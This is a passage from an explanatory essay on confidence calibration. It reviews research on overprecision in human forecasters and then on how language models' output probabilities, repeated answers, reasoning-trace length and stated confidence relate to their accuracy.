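The evidence for overprecision holds up better against both objections. In many studies, the ranges people say they are 90% sure of contain the true figure less than half the time. Most of those studies used trivia questions, but *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found the same among people who make forecasts for a living.

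In a quarterly survey from June 2001 to March 2011, senior finance executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers, predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If the executives were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures about 80% of the time. It did so in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts.

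The question was the same every quarter, and nobody had chosen it because it was misleading. But the forecasts all concern the same ten years of returns, including the 2008 crash, and one extreme year can make thousands of forecasts miss together. Even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained only 59% of the returns.

The width of the ranges is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what happened in a particular year. The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns has historically covered 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve, a 14.5-point range at its center would contain about 34% of them, close to the 36.3% in the survey. Ranges this narrow would therefore have missed about as often even if every one had been centered correctly.

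Noise can also lower the hit rate, because a range of the right width will miss more often if it is in the wrong place. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in range questions to this sort of random variation, and only a modest part to a bias. Random variation doesn't fully explain the executives' results, however. Random errors in width would have made some ranges too wide and others too narrow, but only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

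Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted replied, and those who did might have been unusually sure of themselves. But a study using 50 years of surveys of Japanese chief executives found similar miscalibration. Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market gave narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest and borrow more, though the data can't establish that overprecision was the reason.

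### Weather forecasters, bridge players and doctors

Some groups are much better calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in their review that weather forecasters are quite well calibrated, and noted that forecasters typically have several years' experience of stating probabilities. The classic demonstration is Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's 1977 study of rain and temperature forecasts. In 1987 Gideon Keren found that expert bridge players were almost perfectly calibrated when predicting whether they would make their contracts, while amateurs were overconfident.

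Doctors are the usual example of poor calibration. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported in 1981 that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Ben-David and colleagues cite similar findings for nurses, clinical psychologists, engineers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers.

Feedback is an obvious explanation, and it is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player learns within minutes whether the contract succeeded, while a doctor may never find out what was wrong with a patient who doesn't come back. But the groups also differ in how common the events are, how their cases arise and how hard the task is, all of which affect calibration.

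A doctor who gave every patient the overall rate of pneumonia would be calibrated but, like judge A, couldn't discriminate. The difficulty lies in knowing how far to move from that rate. Suppose 3% of patients with a cough have pneumonia, and one patient has a sign that is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The chance that this patient has pneumonia is

(0.03 × 10) / (0.03 × 10 + 0.97) = 0.24

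A doctor who responds to how striking the sign is, and forgets how rare the disease is, might well put the chance of disease at 80%. Ignoring the overall rate causes less error in predicting rain, because rain is common. In a town where it rains on 25% of days, an equally informative sign would raise the chance of rain to 77%, so a forecaster who ignored the overall rate and said 80% would be only 3 percentage points too high.

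Weather forecasters also have to predict every day's weather, and bridge players get their cards at random, so neither group faces cases that someone picked to mislead them. Doctors see patients whom other people have already selected, and the selection varies. A sign that usually means pneumonia in a hospital may usually mean something milder in a neighborhood clinic, so a doctor who learned the sign in a hospital may be too confident in diagnosing pneumonia at a clinic.

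The difficulty of the task could also make the forecasters look better calibrated than they are. In the town where it rains on 25% of days, anyone who always predicts a dry day will be right 75% of the time, and quiz-takers show neither overconfidence nor underconfidence at about that level of accuracy. A low overconfidence score on such a task would therefore be unsurprising. Good calibration at 10%, 50% and 90% is harder to attribute to task difficulty.

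Keren's comparison of expert and amateur bridge players is more informative than comparisons between professions, because both groups play the same game, with randomly dealt cards and quick results. Quick feedback evidently wasn't enough to make the amateurs well calibrated. The experts had more practice and more skill, but people weren't randomly assigned to become experts, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered, or whether people who judge their chances well are more likely to become experts.

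Expertise without regular practice in stating probabilities seems to help less. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall. They were more confident than nonexperts when they were right, but also at least as confident when they were wrong.

Those results are compatible because experts make fewer mistakes. Suppose a nonexpert gets 60% of the questions right and is 75% confident in right answers and 70% confident in wrong ones. Their average confidence is 73%, so they are overconfident by 13 points. Now suppose an expert gets 80% right and is 85% confident in right answers and 72% confident in wrong ones. Their average confidence is about 82%, so they are overconfident by only about 2 points. The expert's overall calibration looks much better, even though the expert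 is slightly more confident in wrong answers than the nonexpert is.

### Why feedback often fails

The finance executives get feedback too, since anyone can look up how the stock market did. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed the same executives over time and found that they widened their ranges after the market's return fell outside them. According to Benefits Canada, a trade publication that quotes the paper, the average increase was about 7.5 percentage points, and the executives would have needed another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even those with the longest records of forecasts were not well calibrated.

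Boutros and colleagues attribute this to slow learning by people who began with very strong beliefs about how much the market varies. Learning must be even slower because an executive who predicts annual returns gets only one independent result a year, while a weather forecaster gets more than one in a week.

Success can also undo some of the learning. *Managerial Recalibrations*, an earlier paper by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, reports that executives narrowed their ranges when the return fell inside them, although by less than they widened them after a miss. A single hit is no reason to narrow a range that is meant to contain the return four times out of five, and the executives' ranges were already too narrow. Ben-David and colleagues mention that German stock market forecasters also became more overconfident after successful predictions.

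Moore and Healy's students had faster and more complete feedback. After every quiz they saw the correct answers, their own score, the other participant's score and what they had earned from their estimates. Their overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first round of three quizzes to 0.63 in the last, but the trend was not statistically significant. Overplacement didn't improve either. Moore and Healy had predicted this, because students didn't know how hard each new quiz would be, and learning that the last one was hard gave them little information about the next.

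A person who learns only whether each answer was right may not notice that their confidence is miscalibrated. Someone who says "90%" ten times and is right seven times sees mostly successes. To discover the miscalibration, they would have to remember which answers they gave at 90% and count how many were wrong.

### Training people to be calibrated

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of practice with feedback. In each session, people answered 200 questions, stated their confidence and then received a detailed summary of how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first summary. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

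The training helped modestly on several related tasks but not on two others. About a third of the subjects were fairly well calibrated on some tasks before the training, so average overconfidence is a poor predictor of how overconfident any one person is.

Such rapid learning suggests that people learned something simple, perhaps that "100%" should mean never being wrong. They might also have learned to lower all their confidence ratings by about the same amount. That would improve their calibration on new questions of the same difficulty but could worsen it on others. If someone who is overconfident by 10 points on hard questions learns to subtract 10 points from every rating, they will become underconfident by 10 points on questions where they used to be well calibrated, and their AUROC will stay the same.

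Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a training module of less than an hour on probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, compared with no training, in political forecasting tournaments that ran for four years in the 2010s. The questions covered many countries and topics, so the benefit can't have been specific to one subject. But the Brier score also rewards discrimination, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

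Tournament forecasters were also fairly well calibrated. In a 2017 analysis of three years of forecasts, Don Moore and colleagues found overconfidence of only about 3%, mainly in the most confident predictions. Trained forecasters were less overconfident. The participants were volunteers who received regular scores and could revise their forecasts as news came in, so the results may not generalize well to people who are asked about the same events only once.

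Telling people about overconfidence does not seem to reduce it. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, but the warning did not change their average confidence. They also offered half of the students a prize for the best performance, which raised average confidence by 3.6 points without raising accuracy. The rise in confidence was mostly among students who had not been warned, who may have thought the prize was for the most correct answers. A 1982 review by Fischhoff had found that rewards, warnings and clearer instructions were relatively ineffective.

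Koriat and colleagues had more success by asking people to write down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong, which brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Writing down a reason why it might be right had no such effect, presumably because people had already thought of one. But someone who stops to look for a reason against an answer is no longer making a quick judgment.

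## Confidence read from a model's probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers usually have to ask people how confident they are. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers, often computes a probability for every possible answer when choosing one. This output probability can serve as second-order confidence. Language models, which are neural networks, can also answer the same question many times, and the agreement among the answers provides another estimate of confidence. Neither method requires the model to describe its confidence in words, which is a separate ability.

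### From scores to probabilities

Suppose a network has to decide whether a photo shows a cat, a dog or a fox. It first computes a score for each option, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores, z, into probabilities:

P(option k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. If the scores are 4, 2 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. The top option's probability is therefore 54.6/63, or 87%.

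The formula only ensures that the probabilities add up to 100%. If 87% of the answers given a probability of 87% are right, that is a result of training. For each training example, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. This penalty, called the log loss, is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so it is strictly proper.

Suppose the network gives 90% to its choice on many two-option questions, but only 70% of those choices are right. Its average log loss is 0.76, but would be 0.61 if it gave 70% instead. Training makes many small adjustments that reduce the loss, so it tends to correct such overconfidence even when calibration isn't an explicit goal.

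This argument covers only the examples in the training set. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one designed in 2016. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because, even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. That confidence is justified for the training examples but not for new ones. In one training run, log loss on new images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated. Deeper and wider networks had a higher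 ECE, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number, T. At T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top option gets 67% instead of 87%. The options stay in the same order, so the network gives the same answers. To choose T, one finds the value that minimizes log loss on labelled examples that the network didn't train on, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

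Temperature scaling can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence. With scores of 3, 0 and 0, the top option gets 91% at T = 1 and 69% at T = 2. With scores of 2, 0 and −10, it gets 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly, but not when every question has only two options.

The method also assumes that future questions will resemble the ones used to choose T. Suppose the network was right 67% of the time when its confidence was 87%, and T = 2 calibrated it by lowering that confidence to 67%. If the questions get harder and only half of those answers are right, the corrected network is overconfident by 17 points. If they get easier and 87% are right, it is underconfident by 20 points. The network's scores may not show that the questions have changed. A doctor who moves from a hospital to a neighborhood clinic has the same problem.

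### Wordings and meanings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to assign a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital of France is Paris" 20%, and names another city 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of 40%, but the three answers that name Paris have a combined probability of 90%.

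Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because each option has a single label, such as "(B)". An early study at the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), used such questions. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), was well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including some that were hard for it. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", perhaps because the model could no longer just compare concrete options.

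For questions without options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). It is a form of post-answer confidence, and it applies to the meaning of the answer, however the model phrased it.

Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models, presumably because a model already rates its own mistakes as plausible.

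### Predicting success on new kinds of questions

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate their pre-attempt confidence from the question alone. This estimate is called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, they had the model write 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They trained an extra output on the model to predict the label, using log loss.

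P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. To see whether it would work on other tasks, the researchers compared a version trained only on trivia with one also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on the grade-school math problems.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
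| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Grade-school math | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The version trained on trivia distinguished the arithmetic problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't, but its Brier score was almost five times that of the other version, so most of the loss was in calibration. On story completion, its estimates were uniformly low, and it scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Training on more tasks didn't fully solve the problem. On grade-school math, it changed P(IK) from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

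To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for anyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a useful hint or a document containing the answer, which a fixed estimate of the question's difficulty could not explain.

### What post-training changes

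Developers build a language model in two stages. Pre-training uses log loss to teach the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and produces a base model. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often by rewarding good answers.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and adds that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.074. A loss of knowledge probably didn't cause this, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

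One likely cause is that rewarding right answers encourages exaggeration, as the linear score does. If the evidence in a model's training text gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and B 30%, and the model earns a point for each right answer, it does best by always answering A. Kadavath and colleagues similarly say that reward-based training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

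Kadavath and colleagues' reward-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Post-training had therefore mostly made these models' probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can fix.

### Agreement among repeated answers

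When a model writes freely, one can estimate the probability of a meaning by asking the same question several times and counting how often that meaning appears. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The simplest version of the calculation has four steps.

1. Ask the model for the capital of Australia five times, with some randomness. Suppose it answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne".
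2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Another language model can do this by judging whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers. Here the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, which is −Σ share × log share. Here it is 0.95.

The entropy is zero if all five answers mean the same thing and 1.61 if they all have different meanings. Skipping the second step, grouping the answers by meaning, would give 1.61 here because no two wordings are identical, and would make the model look much less certain than it is.

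A simpler measure is the share of the most common answer, which is 60%. Semantic entropy also takes the other answers into account. If the last two answers had both been "Sydney", the share would still be 60%, but the entropy would drop to 0.67. Semantic entropy can rank answers by reliability, but unlike the share, it isn't a probability and can't be calibrated until someone converts it into one.

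Either measure requires the model to answer repeatedly, so five samples take about five times as much computation as one answer, plus some to group them. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, that answer's share of five samples is typically off by about 22 percentage points. With 50 samples, the typical error is about 7 points.

A more serious limitation is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If all five answers are "Sydney", semantic entropy is zero, just as if they were all "Canberra". *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 answers per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly below chance, for errors the model repeated every time. Larger models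 did not make these repeated errors less often. Koriat's theory predicts the same kind of confident mistake in people.

Althoubi's own experiment shows that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. He used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and collected eight answers to each problem on five tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On one set of 500 math problems, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same problem matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons between the two modes. When only problems that both modes often got wrong were counted, nine comparisons had enough problems, and the rate rose in all nine, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model failing on different problems when it reasons.

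Agreement was still a good signal. On the 500 math problems, the larger model's AUROC was 0.94 with reasoning and 0.96 without it. On the other four tests, it was 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without it. But a strong average can hide the cases that matter most, because someone who relies on agreement will trust the errors that the model repeats.

### When agreement is calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) investigated why agreement among a model's repeated answers should match its accuracy, given that training only rewards the model for predicting tokens. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, on questions where 70% of its answers agree, the most common answer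 should be right 70% of the time.

Their explanation extends the argument about log loss from options to meanings. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to certain questions agree, but the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its log loss by making every wording of that answer a little less likely. Training should produce this change if it is easy to learn. But a model writes one token at a time, so it would have to adjust the probabilities of its first token, before the answer is determined. Its internal state must therefore already contain an estimate of how likely it is to give that answer, in any wording.

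Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs that training finds the easy adjustments and that an early estimate of the answer makes them easy. Their theory still predicts which models should be calibrated, and they tested those predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia and math, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters.

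- Base models that answer at once should be calibrated. Nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.
- Post-training that doesn't use log loss may break calibration. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.
- Reasoning before answering may also break calibration, because the model can't predict its answer until it has worked it out. On math problems, even base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned first.

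The second prediction helps explain the GPT-4 result. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers, still with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers with a different loss, was much less well calibrated. This suggests that calibration depends on which loss post-training uses, though the evidence comes from one model family.

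Base models that reasoned about math were underconfident. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails. The most common answer will almost always be right, even though only about 60% of attempts give it. Before a single attempt, 60% is an accurate estimate of the chance of success, but it is much too low as confidence in the most common answer.

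To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone. They tested base models of five sizes on grade-school math problems, with three styles of answer. Models whose answers were easier for the add-on to predict tended to be better calibrated. The add-on doesn't require labels for correct answers, so one could use it to predict where a model will be calibrated before checking any of its answers. Under the theory, a base model is most likely to be calibrated when it answers without reasoning first, which is encouraging for fast judgments.

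### How much the probabilities reveal

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well models' probabilities separate their right answers from their wrong ones, which calibration doesn't show. He had four open models with seven to nine billion parameters each answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. He used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. He calls this a measure of fluency, which recalls the role of ease in people's feeling of rightness.

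Meta-d′ wasn't suitable because it requires a choice between two options. Cacioli instead calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the confidence:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, and I is the amount by which confidence reduces it. An efficiency of 0 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong, and 1 means that it identifies every error. The table gives results at a temperature of 1 for two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ).

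| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Efficiency, TriviaQA | Efficiency, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B (post-trained) | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B (post-trained) | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B (post-trained) | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Even in the best case, the signal leaves 70% of the uncertainty unresolved, but it is still useful. The base version of Llama was right 74% of the time on the half of its answers with the highest log-probability, compared with 48% overall. The two versions of Llama also had similar AUROCs and efficiencies, so in this case post-training seems to have reduced discrimination very little, whatever it did to calibration.

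On TriviaQA, more accurate models tended to have less informative confidence, but this tendency disappeared on NQ, and four models are too few to establish a pattern. Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship on TriviaQA. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that his automatic grader often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The corrected grader still makes mistakes, and more for some models than others, so small differences in the table mean little. Both before and after the correction, confidence was least informative about science and technology in all four models.

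### After a long trace

Reasoning at length changes what the probability of the final answer measures. Suppose a model works through a problem five times. Three traces end with "so the answer is 12" and two with "so the answer is 15". In each case the model then only has to copy the number, and it might assign that number a probability of 99%. All five answers come with 99% confidence, although at least two are wrong. To get the probability of an answer given only the question, one has to average over the traces the model might have written:

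P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

For 12, this is about 60%. The final token's probability is only one term on the right, P(answer | question, trace), which is close to 100% for whatever answer the trace has reached.

Althoubi cites an example from work by Utkarsh Bahuguna, in which answers that disagreed with the majority were as firm as those that agreed. The typical margin corresponded to odds of about 800 million to one. Althoubi's own data suggest that a higher probability can be a bad sign. When he combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right, a higher answer probability from the smaller Qwen3 model raised the predicted chance that the answer was right without reasoning, but lowered it with reasoning. For the larger model, a higher probability lowered the predicted chance in both modes. These results are weights in a formula with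 five other signals, so they don't show that the probability would be misleading on its own.

The doubt may still show in the reasoning trace, where the model could have taken a different path. The simplest measure is the trace's length, since a model may write more when its first approach fails. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on ten sets of questions, treating a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. On average, length separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the models' stated confidence did, with AUROCs within two or three points. Adding the two measures together worked best in 110 of 120 comparisons.

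For one of the models, OpenThinker2, trace length had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia but only 0.62 on difficult graduate-level questions. Devic and colleagues found that longer traces contain more "forking tokens", such as "maybe" and "wait", which appear where many continuations are likely. Counting only the 50 most uncertain kinds of token worked about as well as measuring the length of the whole trace.

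When the researchers sorted 10,000 math problems by difficulty, length still predicted accuracy better than chance within each level, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the link. They also trained a smaller model with a corrected version of a common training method, which normally penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. The AUROC of length still rose, from 0.56 to 0.59, which suggests that the link isn't just a side effect of that flaw. But the gain is small, and all their models derive from one family, Qwen2.5.

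Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after training on reasoning. Althoubi disagrees, because on his 500 math problems length had an average AUROC of about 0.87 for models using reasoning and 0.88 for models without it. He thinks the results differ because the questions did. Devic and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice and factual questions, whose answers vary little in length, while a hard math problem may need a much longer solution than an easy one.

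Guessing also limits how well any measure of confidence can perform on multiple-choice questions. One model in Althoubi's study got 39% of a set of four-option questions right. If it knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, just over half of its right answers were lucky guesses. No signal from the model could distinguish these from unlucky guesses, so even an ideal signal would have an AUROC of only 0.74. A low AUROC on such a test therefore doesn't prove that the signal is poor.

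Some measures that seem more sophisticated depend on length. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in the smaller Qwen3 model's answers to the 500 math problems and got an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 after he adjusted for length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines a popular method that averages token confidence over a sliding window and scores each trace by its lowest average. In tests of one small reasoning model on 500 math problems, ranking traces by length worked at least as well, and the confidence score added nothing once length was known. A longer trace has more chances to contain a low average, even if its reasoning is no worse. How uncertainty changes over a trace may still carry some information of its own. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports AUROCs of up to 0.81 from features such as the slope of the uncertainty.

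Length is hard to turn into a probability, because a long trace for one model or subject may be a short one for another. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test, but the two groups overlapped substantially. Of the signals Althoubi measured, length lost the most discrimination, or nearly the most, when he moved from his main set of math problems to other tests. When he transferred a combined measure between model families, its rankings mostly held up but its calibration got worse. A formula fitted to Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.34 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.10 for one fitted to Olmo-3 itself.

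Which confidence signals are practical can depend on access to the model. *SELFDOUBT* reports that commercial services for reasoning models don't reveal token probabilities and that sampling many answers is expensive. Measuring the length of a reasoning trace takes little compute where the trace is visible, but a quick judgment has no trace. Without token probabilities, the remaining options for a quick judgment are to sample repeated answers or ask the model how confident it is.

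## How a language model forms the confidence it states

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and, when asked how sure it is, adds "90%". The model writes this stated confidence one token at a time, like any other text. It might come up with the number only when asked, or it might have already computed a similar estimate while answering. The number might just be the probability the model assigned to "Canberra" when it answered, or it might depend on other information.

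Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied both questions, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. All the authors work for Google DeepMind, which leads Gemma's development, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The model answered trivia questions in a few words, without a reasoning trace, and then chose a confidence category such as "almost certain". Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained some information about accuracy.

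### When the model computes its confidence

Gemma 3 27B processes each token in 62 successive layers. At each layer it represents the token as a list of 5,376 numbers, called activations. A mechanism called attention lets a token's activations use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In these experiments, a line break came after the answer and before the request for a rating, so the activations at the line break couldn't depend on the request.

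If the model computed its confidence only when asked for it, it would do so at the colon, the last token before the rating. Interfering with the line break, which the researchers did in several ways, should then make no difference.

Steering means adding a pattern to the activations and seeing how the output changes. The researchers found patterns that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Adding the high-confidence pattern at the line break raised the ratings, and adding the low-confidence pattern lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, mostly in layers 30 to 35, but had no effect at the token right after the line break.

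Patching means damaging the model's input and then repairing one spot. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages to remove the information about what the answer was, and the model's confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. They then copied activations from an undamaged run into one token at one layer. Repairing the line break restored part of the original confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Repairing the final colon restored nearly all of it, but only in later layers.

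To test whether the line break stored confidence in the answer or just the answer itself, the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. Ratings fell when a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose when the swap went the other way. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the line break must carry information about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

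Attention blocking prevents information at one token from reaching another. The researchers used a short prompt to request a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10%, the same as in a control test | – |
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
| From the line break to the final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |

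These results suggest that the model evaluates the answer at the line break and reads out the result later. But with the original, longer prompt, blocking the connection from the line break to the colon had no effect. The researchers think the information passed through the more than 100 tokens in between instead. Results with the short prompt support this explanation, but even there, blocking the direct connection left most ratings intact, so that connection can't be the only route.

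Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, not the only one. They found a similar pattern with math and multiple-choice questions and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The results were mostly similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but erasing the line break's activations had little effect there, apparently because the reasoning trace held much of the same information. They tested only three models, none with more than 27 billion parameters, and most of the tests used short answers without reasoning. The mechanism could be different when a larger model rates its confidence in a long analysis.

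### More than the output probability

The researchers tested whether stated confidence repeats the output probability by trying to predict the ratings from six measures of the answer's token probabilities. Together these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Another analysis in the same paper found that the line-break activations explained about 75%, so the share depends on the method. The comparison also favors the activations because they consist of thousands of numbers, which can capture more information than six measures can.

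Steering and patching provide stronger evidence that stated confidence is not a readout of the probabilities for the answer's first token. The activations at the token just before the answer produce those probabilities, but interfering with these activations didn't change the confidence ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a "richer evaluation" of how well the answer fits the question. They see this as a second-order form of confidence, in which the signal behind the confidence rating is partly separate from the one behind the choice of answer. The additional information evidently didn't make the ratings better at identifying errors, since their AUROC for correctness was 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

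### Commitment and correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, examines what the additional information might be. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a second phase, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The first phase didn't mention this decision.

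Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. The average difference for output probabilities was not distinguishable from zero.

Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B just after the answer, before the model saw the second prompt. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's later decision and whether its answer was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for the decision and 0.66 for correctness. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. The information about the decision therefore emerges mostly once the model has an answer.

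The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 could arise even if the model is estimating correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% confident in half its answers and 80% confident in the rest, and withholds only the answers at 60%. Its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned, which a probe can't recover from the model.

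A simple cut-off could produce the gap, so Kumaran ran a further test on the four models that answered without reasoning, using two sets of questions. He subtracted from stated confidence the part that output probability could predict. The remainder predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When he instead subtracted from output probability the part that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness.

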